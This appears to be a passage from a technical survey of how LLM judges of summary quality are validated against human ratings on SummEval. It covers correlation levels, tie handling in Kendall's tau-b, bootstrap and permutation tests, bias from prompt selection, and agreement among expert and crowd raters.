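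In a full-sized benchmark, the pooled coefficient mostly reflects comparisons between summaries of different articles. SummEval's 1,600 summaries make 1,279,200 pairs, and only 12,000 of these (less than 1%) contain two summaries of the same article.

### The same scores, grouped differently

Wang and colleagues published both summary-level and pooled coefficients for the same SummEval scores, so their study is the clearest test of how the choice between them changes the result. The table shows the average rho over the four aspects. BARTScore, the likelihood measure based on the model BART, appears in two versions that received different extra training.

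| Method | Summary-level | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 100-point scale | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| ChatGPT, stars | 0.417 | 0.385 |
| ChatGPT, stars, with reference | 0.411 | 0.385 |
| ChatGPT, 100-point scale, with reference | 0.402 | 0.378 |
| BARTScore, trained on news summaries | 0.385 | 0.355 |
| BARTScore, also trained on paraphrases | 0.379 | 0.387 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | 0.176 |

Pooling lowers ChatGPT's figures by up to 0.057 and changes the ranking. At the summary level, all four ChatGPT prompts beat both versions of BARTScore. With pooling, none beats the better version, though the margins are tiny. The prompt with a 100-point scale and no reference drops from the best of the four to the worst. The effect also varies by aspect. For that prompt, pooling lowers rho for consistency from 0.432 to 0.339 but raises it for relevance from 0.439 to 0.455.

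So the worked example should not be read as a rule that pooling flatters a judge. Here it mostly did the reverse.

### Why averages over many articles agree better

System-level coefficients tend to be higher for a simple reason: random errors in individual scores shrink when one averages over many articles. Suppose people and judge agree only about a fixed quality of each system, and everything else in their scores is independent noise of equal size. If the Pearson correlation within an article is r, the correlation between averages over m articles is then roughly

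r(system) = m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If a judge's errors were all random, averaging over 100 articles would raise an r of only 0.20 to 0.96. Real judges do much less well because many of their errors are not random. A judge that overrates one system's style will do so on every article, so averaging does not remove the error.

Shen and colleagues' results indicate the size of the effect for an LLM judge. They used ChatGPT's reason-then-score ratings to compare the 12 systems two at a time. For each article, the system with the higher score earned a point, or half a point for a tie, and the system with more points over 100 articles won. On average over the four aspects, ChatGPT picked the same winner as the experts in 58.5 of 66 pairs, or 89%. That corresponds to a tau of about 0.77, whereas the pooled tau for the same ratings was 0.322. GPT-4 had a higher pooled tau, 0.427, but agreed with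 the experts on slightly fewer pairs, 56 of 66, so a judge that is better at grading summaries is not necessarily better at ranking the systems that wrote them.

A similar increase appears outside summarisation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of how chatbots behave. Pearson's r for ratings of how guarded the answers were was 0.60 across single answers and 0.78 across each chatbot's average ratings.

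The difference between system-level and summary-level coefficients can look large when they come from different papers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) reports a system-level tau of 0.72 for ROUGE-L on relevance, using CNN/DailyMail articles. In the table that Liu and colleagues published with G-Eval, ROUGE-L has a summary-level tau of 0.237 for relevance, also on CNN/DailyMail articles. A reader could conclude from the first number that counting shared words works well, and from the second that it hardly works.

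But the two figures come from different sets of summaries, so the level at which the correlation is calculated explains only part of the gap, and perhaps a small part. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly large language models, some of which could barely follow instructions to summarise. Average relevance ranged from 1.84 to 4.60 on a five-point scale, and differences that wide make the models easy to rank. Their raters were also crowd workers, while SummEval's scores come from experts. When they repeated the calculation on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries, ROUGE-L's system-level tau for relevance was only 0.30.

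SummEval also reports system-level correlations, calculated with 11 reference summaries per article. ROUGE-L's system-level tau for relevance is 0.235, almost exactly the same as its summary-level tau. ROUGE-1's tau rises, as expected, from an average of 0.15 over the four aspects at the summary level to 0.43 at the system level, though some of that rise may come from the extra references. The 0.43 is slightly higher than the 0.418 of G-Eval with GPT-4, but G-Eval's figure is a summary-level correlation, so the comparison doesn't show that ROUGE-1, a word-counting formula from 2004, grades summaries as well as GPT-4 does.

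### Comparing the main studies

Liu and colleagues calculated correlations at the summary level over all 16 systems, as did Wang and colleagues in their main table, whereas Shen and colleagues pooled 1,200 summaries from the 12 abstractive systems. The GPT-4 judge of Liu and colleagues, with a rho of 0.514, is therefore not necessarily better than that of Shen and colleagues, with 0.482. The calculation alone can change rho by more than this difference of 0.032. The version of BARTScore trained on news summaries has an average rho of 0.385 at the summary level and 0.355 when pooled over all 16 systems. Shen and colleagues reused the same scores without the four extractive systems and got a pooled rho of 0.396, which is 0.041 higher than with all 16.

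Correlations are safer to compare within a study than between studies, because a single study calculates them the same way for every method. Comparisons between studies need at least the same level of aggregation, the same summarization systems and the same coefficient.

### Ties and tau-b

Two summaries with the same score have no order, so they count neither as an agreement nor as a disagreement. The usual way to allow for this is a version of Kendall's coefficient called tau-b:

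τ_b = (C − D) / √[ (C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j) ]

C and D are again the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs. T_h is the number of pairs that tie only in the human scores, and T_j is the number that tie only in the judge's. The formula leaves out pairs that tie in both. Without ties, it reduces to the simple formula.

Tau-b has an awkward property: a judge can improve its coefficient by making fewer distinctions, even when those distinctions are right more often than not. Suppose people rank six summaries of one article from A, the best, to F, the worst:

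| Summary | Judge's score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4 |
| B | 4.3 | 4 |
| C | 3.9 | 4 |
| D | 3.2 | 3 |
| E | 2.8 | 3 |
| F | 2.9 | 3 |

When the judge's scores keep their decimals, the judge agrees with the people on 13 of the 15 pairs and disagrees on A–B and E–F, so tau-b is 11/15, or 0.73. Rounding the scores turns six pairs into ties. The judge had ordered four of these correctly and two incorrectly, so rounding loses useful information. Tau-b still rises to 9/√(9 × 15), or 0.77, because C is now 9, D is 0 and T_j is 6. Rho falls from 0.886 to 0.878.

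Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4. Its whole-number scores have the higher tau (0.446 against 0.418), while its probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie, have the higher rho (0.514 against 0.502). The pattern holds for each of the four aspects, so it does not come from averaging them. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the ties and warn that the higher tau is not a fair comparison with other methods.

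By a rough calculation, if the human scores have few ties and the judge's tau is around 0.42, turning the judge's close calls into ties raises tau-b unless the judge gets about 60% or more of those calls right. GPT-4 probably got more than half of its close calls right, but less than about 60%.

The problem affects comparisons between different kinds of judge. UniEval, the trained evaluator from 2022, gives decimal scores, while ChatGPT with the star prompt gives whole stars. At the summary level on SummEval, UniEval is ahead in rho (0.474 against 0.417), but the two are nearly level in tau (0.377 against 0.374). In the study by Shen and colleagues, which used tau-b, BARTScore beat both ChatGPT prompts in rho but not in tau. Ties probably explain this result too, because BARTScore's scores hardly ever tie.

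Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) argue against tau-b in *Ties Matter* with a small example in which some human scores tie. People give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets only one pair wrong. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it assigns different scores to the four translations that people rated equally. Tau-b is almost the same for both metrics, 0.78 and 0.77, because the formula gives no credit for correctly predicting a tie.

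They propose using accuracy instead, defined as the share of pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly leaves tied. By this measure, the two metrics score 0.93 and 0.60. For metrics that almost never produce exact ties, they count score differences below a threshold as ties, and choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy. On a set of English–German translations, a GPT-4 judge called GEMBA, which tied on about 70% of pairs, ranked first of 18 metrics by tau-b, sixth by this accuracy, and 15th by an older version of tau that counts a metric's ties as mistakes.

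Their accuracy measure may not be better for SummEval. In the translation data, most ties are between translations in which professional translators found no errors, so those ties are evidence of equal quality. In SummEval, a tie between two averages of three ratings on a five-point scale may only mean that the scale was too coarse to show a difference.

### Articles on which every summary gets the same score

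If a judge gives all 16 summaries of an article a 5 for consistency, the formulas for rho, tau-b and Pearson's r divide zero by zero. The same happens when the experts' scores are all equal.

In practice, when a judge gives all the summaries of an article the same score, researchers leave that article out of the summary-level average. This can raise the coefficient if the judge tends to give equal scores on the articles it finds hard. Suppose a judge has an average rho of 0.50 on 90 articles and gives identical scores on the other ten. Leaving out the ten gives 0.50, and counting each as zero gives 0.45. Neither method is quite right, because the first ignores articles the judge may have found hard, and the second lowers the judge's average even when people saw no differences either.

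Deutsch and colleagues tested how much a metric could gain from this. They took Metric-X, a translation metric with finely graded scores, and sorted its scores into a few broad bands. In many groups, all the translations then had the same score, so those groups dropped out of the average. The average tau-b over the remaining groups rose by a large margin, even though the scores had only become less precise. They also found the effect in a competition. The metric MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 groups and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 groups, Metric-X had a tau-b of 0.296, higher than MaTESe's.

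Pooled and system-level coefficients are rarely undefined, because that would require all the summaries, or all the systems' averages, to have the same score. A study that reports a summary-level coefficient should state how many articles it left out.

### Which calculation gives the most stable results

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of these measures. It combines the three coefficients with the three groupings above and a fourth, which correlates each system's scores across articles and then averages over systems. It applies all 12 combinations to 32 metrics, 18 of them OpenAI models with different prompts and settings, on six datasets including SummEval. On SummEval, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically, and changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient.

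To test stability, they split the articles of each dataset into two random halves, ranked the metrics on each half, and computed the tau between the two rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times. The averages over all the datasets were:

| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Summary-level | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| System-level | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.486 |
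| Within each system | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.618 |

The pooled Pearson coefficient was the most stable and the best at distinguishing between two metrics in significance tests. System-level rho and tau performed poorly on both criteria, which is unsurprising given that some datasets have only five or six systems to rank.

Gao and colleagues also averaged between one and ten answers from each model, which gives finer scores. They expected agreement with people to improve, at least until the model's scores were as finely graded as the human ones. Pooled and summary-level rho rose, but tau and the system-level coefficients hardly changed. Finer scores also raised rho but not tau in the G-Eval results.

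Stability is a reason to prefer rho or Pearson's r to tau for LLM judges, but it is a weaker reason to prefer pooling. A pooled coefficient can be very repeatable and still depend on whether the judge is harsher on some articles than on others, which does not matter to someone choosing between summaries of one article. The summary-level coefficient is better for that use, and the table suggests that it is only slightly less stable.

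## How much uncertainty 16 systems and 100 articles leave

Gao and colleagues tested stability by splitting the articles in half, but the same systems had written the summaries in both halves. People who use an LLM judge apply it to new systems as well as new articles. SummEval has only 16 systems, so its correlations are less certain than one might expect from 1,600 summaries.

### Why 1,600 summaries count for fewer

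If the 1,600 pairs of scores were independent, a coefficient would be very precise. For a rho of 0.5, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.54. (In repeated studies, 95% of such intervals should contain the true value.)

But the scores are not all independent, because they are grouped by system and by article. If a judge overrates one system's style, its errors on that system's 100 summaries are closer to one observation than to 100, much as a survey that asks 16 people 100 questions each still samples only 16 people. Scores for the 16 summaries of a confusing article are also related.

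Summaries from the same system tend to resemble each other, so when statisticians estimate a simple average, they divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)k, where m is the number of summaries per system and k is the share of the variation that comes from differences between systems. With 100 summaries per system and a k of only 0.1, the 1,600 summaries carry about as much information as 147 independent ones (1,600/10.9). This is only a rough guide for a correlation, which isn't a simple average.

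### Resampling the systems as well as the articles

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the existing data. In their 2021 paper, Deutsch and colleagues adapted it to a grid of systems and articles:

1. Draw 16 systems at random from the 16. Each can come up more than once, so a typical draw contains only about ten different systems.
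2. Draw 100 articles from the 100 in the same way.
3. Take the scores for those systems on those articles and compute the correlation.
4. Repeat many times, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

Researchers can also resample only the articles, which gives an interval for how the coefficient might change with new articles and the same 16 systems.

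Deutsch and colleagues then tested which intervals are reliable on new data. They randomly divided SummEval's systems and articles into two sets, each with eight systems and 50 articles. They computed a 95% interval from one set, checked whether it contained the correlation in the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The metric was QAEval, which generates questions from the reference summary and counts how many can be answered correctly from the machine's summary. The table shows how often the interval contained the other set's Pearson correlation between QAEval scores and the experts' relevance ratings.

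| Method | System-level | Summary-level |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling systems and articles | 98% | 93% |
| Resampling systems only | 81% | 73% |
| Resampling articles only | 70% | 73% |
| Fisher's formula, without resampling | 87% | 100% |

At the system level, resampling only the articles gave intervals that missed the new correlation 30% of the time. Resampling only the systems missed it less often, so the choice of systems seems to add more uncertainty than the choice of articles.

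Deutsch and colleagues treat 95% as the ideal, which is debatable because the new correlation also comes from a small sample and has its own random error. If the errors are roughly normal, a correct 95% interval would contain a second estimate of the same kind only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the intervals are somewhat too wide when both systems and articles are resampled, and still too narrow when only the articles are.

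### What the interval for ROUGE-2 means

For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, resampling both systems and articles gives a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the system-level tau. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that this means ROUGE-2 puts between 9% and 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order, or about 11 to 65 of the 120 pairs, so it might do no better than a coin toss. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, since most of the bootstrap results fall well inside the interval.

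On TAC 2008, an older summarisation dataset, the interval for ROUGE-2 was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74. TAC 2008 has 48 inputs, about half as many as SummEval, but 58 systems.

Summary-level intervals are narrower than system-level ones because averaging 100 correlations cancels much of the random error. If the true rho within an article is 0.5, the rho for one article's 16 summaries has a standard error of about 0.22. Averaging over 100 articles reduces this to 0.022, giving an interval of about ±0.04. This interval understates the uncertainty for new systems, because the same 16 systems summarised every article.

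### Scoring the whole test set

Automatic scores cost much less than human ratings, so Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, averaged each system's automatic scores over all 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set. The human averages still came from the 100 rated articles. The variance of the automatic averages fell by about 99%, and the metrics' rankings of the systems became almost constant.

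Scoring more articles narrowed the intervals for the system-level tau on SummEval by 51% on average when only the articles were resampled, but by only 14% when the systems were resampled as well. More articles therefore do not make up for having only 16 systems. The human averages were also still noisy. The system rankings from two random samples of 100 articles had a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85 with each other.

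An LLM judge could also score the whole test set, but scoring 16 systems on four aspects with G-Eval's 20 runs per prompt would take nearly 15 million answers. The extra scores would help only at the system level, because a summary-level coefficient needs a human score for every summary.

### A rough interval for an LLM judge

All the intervals above are for older metrics, not LLM judges. A judge that agrees more closely with human raters could well have a narrower interval.

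Fisher's formula gives a rough idea of what 16 systems allow. It converts the coefficient to a scale on which errors are close to normal, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts back. For a Spearman correlation over n systems, the 95% limits are

tanh[ arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 × √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(n − 3) ]

With 16 systems, a rho of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.81 (arctanh(0.5) is 0.549, with a margin of 0.577). Narrowing the interval to about 0.4 to 0.6 would take roughly 240 systems.

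The formula assumes that the systems' average scores are normally distributed and that the 16 systems are an independent sample of the kind of system the judge will grade later. Both assumptions are doubtful. Deutsch and colleagues found that scores in their datasets were generally not normally distributed, and many of SummEval's systems were trained on the same CNN/DailyMail articles, so they probably behave in similar ways.

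This interval also doesn't apply to G-Eval's rho of 0.514, which is a summary-level average. No published interval for that figure seems to allow for both new systems and new articles. The held-out test with QAEval allows a guess at how wide one would be. At the summary level, intervals from resampling both systems and articles captured 93% of the new correlations, while intervals from resampling articles alone captured 73%. If errors are normal, resampling both must give intervals about 1.6 times as wide. That would widen ±0.04 to about ±0.07, or 0.43 to 0.57 for a rho of 0.5. The true interval for an LLM judge could be wider or narrower, because this ratio comes from a different metric and from Pearson's coefficient.

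### Testing one judge against another

Two judges can differ reliably even if their confidence intervals overlap, because they score the same summaries. An unlucky choice of articles may lower both correlations, and much of that effect then cancels out in the difference between them.

A permutation test makes use of this by randomly swapping the two judges' scores for some of the summaries and recalculating the difference between the two coefficients. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the real one. In the 2021 paper, BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, was significantly better than every other metric at the summary level, although nearly all the metrics' intervals overlapped.

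Deutsch and colleagues checked how well such tests detect a real difference by comparing ROUGE-1 with a damaged version that scored only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the difference most often, while Williams' test, a common choice in machine translation research, almost never did. But the permutation test swaps scores one summary at a time, which again treats the summaries as separate units, so it may overstate the certainty of results for new systems.

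Gao and colleagues ran this test on every pair of their 32 evaluators, which included LLM judges. On SummEval, the average p-value was between 0.07 and 0.10 for summary-level rho, depending on the aspect, and between 0.14 and 0.17 for system-level rho. When they ranked the evaluators on two random halves of the articles, the two rankings had a tau of 0.81 to 0.87 at the summary level and 0.62 to 0.76 at the system level. A tau of 0.81 means that about one pair of evaluators in ten changes order between the halves, and a tau of 0.62 means about one in five. Many of these pairs are easy to order because the evaluators range from simple word-matching formulas to GPT-4o, so judges of similar quality must change order more often.

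Published rankings of LLM judges often depend on small differences in correlation. In *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o ranks second on SummEval with a rho of 0.522, and GPT-4o mini ranks fourth with 0.507. A difference of 0.015 on one benchmark is weak evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge.

Older metrics are hard to rank too. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021) drew 10,000 bootstrap samples from SummEval's summaries and counted a pair of metrics as settled if the same one won in at least 97.5% of them. This was true of 64% of pairs for relevance but only 42% for fluency. They resampled summaries individually, so even these shares are probably too high for conclusions about new systems.

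The same problem affects *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024), which compares G-Eval's probability weighting with taking the LLM judge's most likely score. Almost all the improvements from weighting were significant, but the significance test treats the 1,600 summaries as one series.

Two studies of LLM judges on other tasks show that resampling practice still varies. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) resampled single responses. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) resampled whole sessions, keeping all eight ratings of a session together, which is safer when ratings come in groups.

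When the difference between two judges isn't significant, one may still be better, because the sample may be too small to show it. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Braun and colleagues used one to see whether metrics correlated equally well with the human ratings after SummEval was machine-translated into other languages. With a margin of 0.05, they found equivalence in 56% of cases, and in only 31% after correcting for the number of tests. Claims that a small model judges summaries as well as GPT-4 need this kind of test.

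### Whether a judge could replace an expert

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask whether a judge could replace a human rater. Their test leaves out one expert at a time and checks, for each rating, whether the judge or the omitted expert comes closer to the remaining experts. The judge gets a 20-percentage-point advantage because it is much cheaper than an expert. It passes if, with this advantage, it does significantly better than at least half of the experts, which means at least two of the three in SummEval.

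None of the six models tested passed on SummEval with a plain prompt. The test covered 6,400 items, four for each summary, so a shortage of data doesn't explain these failures. When the prompt included four examples with human scores, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat more than half of the experts on average across repeated samples of 100 items.

This test measures closeness rather than order, and on SummEval a judge can do well on one and poorly on the other. Mistral-v3 had the lowest Pearson correlation with the experts of the six, only 0.12, but it was at least as close as the missing expert 62% of the time, more often than any other judge. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, but was at least as close only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of the human ratings. If most ratings are high, a judge that gives high marks to almost everything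 will usually be close.

### Five systems and 30 patents

A high correlation can mean very little when there are few systems. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared human and LLM ratings of patent summaries. Master's students rated summaries that five systems wrote of 30 patents, and each correlation compares the five systems' average scores. On ratings of clarity, the rho between the students and the LLM judge was 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for Llama-3-8B, but neither was statistically significant.

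The rho of 0.82 results if GPT-4 gave two of the systems, XLNet and a version of T5, the same average clarity score of 3.2. (The published table lists 3.32 for T5, but 30 whole-number ratings cannot average 3.32.) Rho would have been 0.90 if XLNet had scored slightly higher than T5, and 0.70 if it had scored slightly lower.

Nguyen and colleagues report significant correlations for accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and conclude that LLMs can evaluate summaries as effectively as people. GPT-4's three Spearman correlations (rho) are between 0.87 and 0.90. But the paper's significance marks are identical for Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, so they appear to come from the test for Pearson's r. Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders. In an exact two-sided test on ranks without ties, perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Swapping two neighbouring systems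 lowers rho to 0.90 and raises the p-value to 10/120, or 0.083, so only perfect agreement would be significant at the 5% level. Nguyen and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation.

### Choosing the best prompt

A small sample makes a coefficient imprecise but does not by itself bias it upward. With a different set of 16 systems, G-Eval's rho might have been lower or higher. Trying many prompts or models on SummEval and reporting the best result does bias the coefficient upward, because the best result probably reflects chance as well as quality.

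Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and their measured rhos vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best of the ten will score about 0.03 above its true value. With 20 prompts, the excess is nearly 0.04, about as large as G-Eval's published lead over UniEval.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with six settings, using three scales and either a single answer or the average of ten on each. Across all their datasets, GPT-4o's average pooled correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.58 depending on the setting. Some of this difference comes from the settings themselves, since averaging ten answers helped on every scale. But a researcher who tried all six settings on one dataset and kept the best would not know how much of the gain was luck.

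The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one part of the data and test them on another. Fujinuma set aside 10% of SummEval's articles to tune his method. This tests the settings on new articles but not on new systems, because the same 16 systems wrote the summaries in both parts. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) uses SummEval for development and a different dataset, RoSE, for the final comparison, which is a stronger precaution.

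Selection probably explains little of the basic agreement between GPT-4 and the experts. Liu, Yang and colleagues found a rho of 0.493 even with a GPT-4 prompt that included no criteria. That prompt was only the baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to search for a wording that would raise its correlation.

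## Whose ratings count as the human judgement

GPT-4's rho of about 0.5 on SummEval measures its agreement with the average ratings of three experts. Five crowd workers rated the same summaries, and including their ratings can lower the correlation far more than most changes of prompt or model do. The experts also disagreed with one another fairly often, so some of the judge's apparent error is noise in the human ratings.

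### How well the experts agreed

Fabbri and colleagues showed raters summaries in sets of five, each including the reference summary as a common point of comparison. The raters therefore graded each summary alongside others, whereas most LLM judges receive only one at a time.

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same summary, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random among the summaries. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

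At first the experts agreed less than the crowd workers, with an alpha of 0.413 against 0.492. Fabbri and colleagues considered both too low and asked the experts to do a second round. If one expert's score was more than two points from another's, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, that expert rechecked the score. If scores were more than two points apart without that pattern, all three looked again. They could see each other's earlier scores during this round, and alpha rose to 0.713.

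The 0.713, which the paper calls a kappa, therefore does not measure agreement among three people working independently. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average. A second look removes obvious mistakes, which helps if the ratings are to serve as a target for metrics, but the 0.413 seems a fairer measure of how far people agree about summaries.

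The higher figure also appears to cover all four aspects at once. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.55 for coherence alone and 0.40 for relevance alone, calculated from the published ratings. An overall alpha can exceed these because the experts gave most systems nearly full marks for consistency and fluency and lower marks for coherence and relevance, so the likely score depends heavily on the aspect. For coherence, the three experts gave the same score to only 12% of the summaries and three different scores to 21%. For relevance, the shares were 14% and 19%.

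### Experts and crowd workers

When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for every summary, the Pearson correlation between the experts and the crowd was close to 0. Their examples give an idea of how this looks in practice:

| Summary | Aspect | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palace guard, well written | coherence | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Palace guard, with factual errors | consistency | 2.0 | 3.4 |
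| Palace guard, "camera" three times in a row | fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| The same | consistency | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Reference summary about a footballer, ending in a link | relevance | 2.3 | 4.4 |

For the three summaries about the guard, the crowd's average scores stay between 2.8 and 4.0 on every aspect, while the experts' range from 1.7 to 5.0. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers let one overall impression influence all four scores. In the "camera" summary, the crowd workers seem to have treated repetition as a factual problem.

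Carelessness alone can't explain why the crowd workers' scores had almost no relation to the experts' scores, since an alpha of 0.492 means that the crowd workers agreed with one another about something. The mismatch is strange, given that both groups worked from the same instructions.

Most later researchers who use SummEval leave out the crowd ratings, so the "human judgement" in their results comes from the same three experts. *HaRiM+* (2022), which introduced another automatic metric, uses only the expert ratings and cites earlier studies that did the same.

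### Seventeen judges against eight raters or three

Cong and colleagues did include crowd workers' ratings. They had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the four aspects. Each prompt contained the article, the summary, SummEval's definition of one aspect and an instruction to answer with a whole number from 1 to 5.

To turn these ratings into one quality estimate per summary, they used a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that is useful when several examiners mark the same work. It treats a rating as the result of how good the work is, how strict the examiner is and how hard it is to do well on the criterion:

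log [ P(c + 1) / P(c) ] = quality − rater's severity − aspect's severity − threshold

P(c) is the probability of score c, and the threshold measures how hard it is to get from c to the next score up. Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the aspect's severity is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the higher score is about 1.6 times as likely as the lower one. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the higher score is about 4.5 times as likely.

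Using the model's quality estimates instead of total scores should not change rho, which depends only on how the summaries are ranked. Every rater scored every summary on every aspect, so a strict rater lowers all the summaries' scores alike, and both measures should rank the summaries in the same order.

Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human ratings and to the judges' ratings, then correlated the two sets of estimates:

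| Human raters | Judges | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | 0.371 |
| All eight | The seven with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.408 |
| Three experts | The same seven | 0.688 |

Dropping the five crowd workers raised rho by 0.28, compared with less than 0.04 for dropping the ten smallest judges. The 0.28 is more than twice the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in G-Eval, and is roughly the increase expected if the crowd's ratings were uncorrelated with both the experts' and the judges'. If the crowd's average and the experts' average were equally spread, adding five such raters to the three experts would lower rho from 0.688 to 0.688 × 3/√(3² + 5²), or about 0.35.

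Cong and colleagues' 0.688 is in line with the closest comparison, the coefficients of about 0.7 that Yamamoto and Kuroki found for combined aspects. It doesn't mean that a few small models outperform GPT-4, for which G-Eval reported 0.514, because the two figures were calculated differently. G-Eval's figure is a summary-level correlation for a single judge, with the aspects treated separately. Cong and colleagues combined seven judges and all four aspects, which tends to raise a correlation, and pooled the summaries of all 100 articles.

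Language models do not always agree more with experts than with non-experts. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human ratings or labels. On the datasets with graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models perhaps do, but call this speculative. The experts and non-experts mostly rated different material, so their tasks may also have differed in difficulty. In SummEval the two groups rated the same summaries, which makes the comparison fairer, but SummEval is only one dataset.

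### Different cases are hard for people and for models

Besides the correlation in quality, Cong and colleagues examined whether people and models have trouble with the same cases. For each summary and aspect, they averaged the absolute difference between each rater's actual rating and the rating the Rasch model predicted. They call this average residual hardness. A large value means that the ratings were erratic even after allowing for the summary's quality and the raters' strictness.

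Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and aspect, human hardness and model hardness were only weakly correlated (rho = 0.089). The correlation was 0.092 with just the three experts and the seven larger judges, so the crowd raters and the smallest models don't explain the weak correlation.

The mismatch between models and people depended on the aspect being rated. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its hardness was above that group's median. 74.7% of consistency ratings were hard for the models, compared with 50.8% for people. Coherence ratings were more often hard for people (57.3%) than for the models (34.8%). Fluency and relevance showed almost no gap. Checking facts against an article seems to be harder for small models than for people, and the consistency gap remained, at 26 percentage points, when the comparison included only experts and larger judges.

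A simple classifier could partly predict which cases would be easy for people and hard for models. Given one such case and one other, it would pick the right one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For consistency ratings, its most useful clues included the numbers and negations in the summary, which fits the idea that fact-checking is what makes these cases hard for models.

But residual hardness is an indirect measure. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality score, so a fluent summary full of errors will produce large residuals even if all the raters agree about it. Each hardness score is also based on only a few ratings, and noise in both sets of scores would push their correlation towards zero. The finding that the hard cases differ by aspect is more reliable than the exact value of 0.089.

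### What random error does to a correlation

If the experts' scores contain random error, even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with them. Suppose the human score is a true score plus an error that has nothing to do with the true score or with the judge. The error widens the spread of the human scores but adds nothing to what they share with the judge's scores, so the correlation shrinks. Statisticians call this attenuation:

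r(observed) = r(true) × √(R_human × R_judge)

Reliability (R) is the share of the variation in the scores that is not random error. If the judge's scores have no random error and the human scores have a reliability of 0.70, the highest possible correlation is √0.70, or about 0.84. An observed correlation of 0.514 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.514/0.84, or about 0.61.

Ignoring the judge's noise is reasonable for G-Eval. Elangovan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.74 between its separate runs on both coherence and relevance, so an average over 20 such runs would have a reliability of about 0.98.

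The human reliability is harder to pin down. Treating alpha as the reliability of one expert, the average of three experts has a reliability of 3α/(1 + 2α). The available alphas give these results:

| Alpha used | Reliability of three experts | Highest possible correlation | 0.514 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (relevance) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.413 (first round) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
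| 0.55 (coherence) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 0.713 (second round) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

So 0.70 is a plausible value, and the corrected correlation is between 0.55 and 0.63. The correction is only rough, because the formula is for Pearson's r and these alphas cover summaries of all the articles, whereas G-Eval's figure is a rho calculated within each article.

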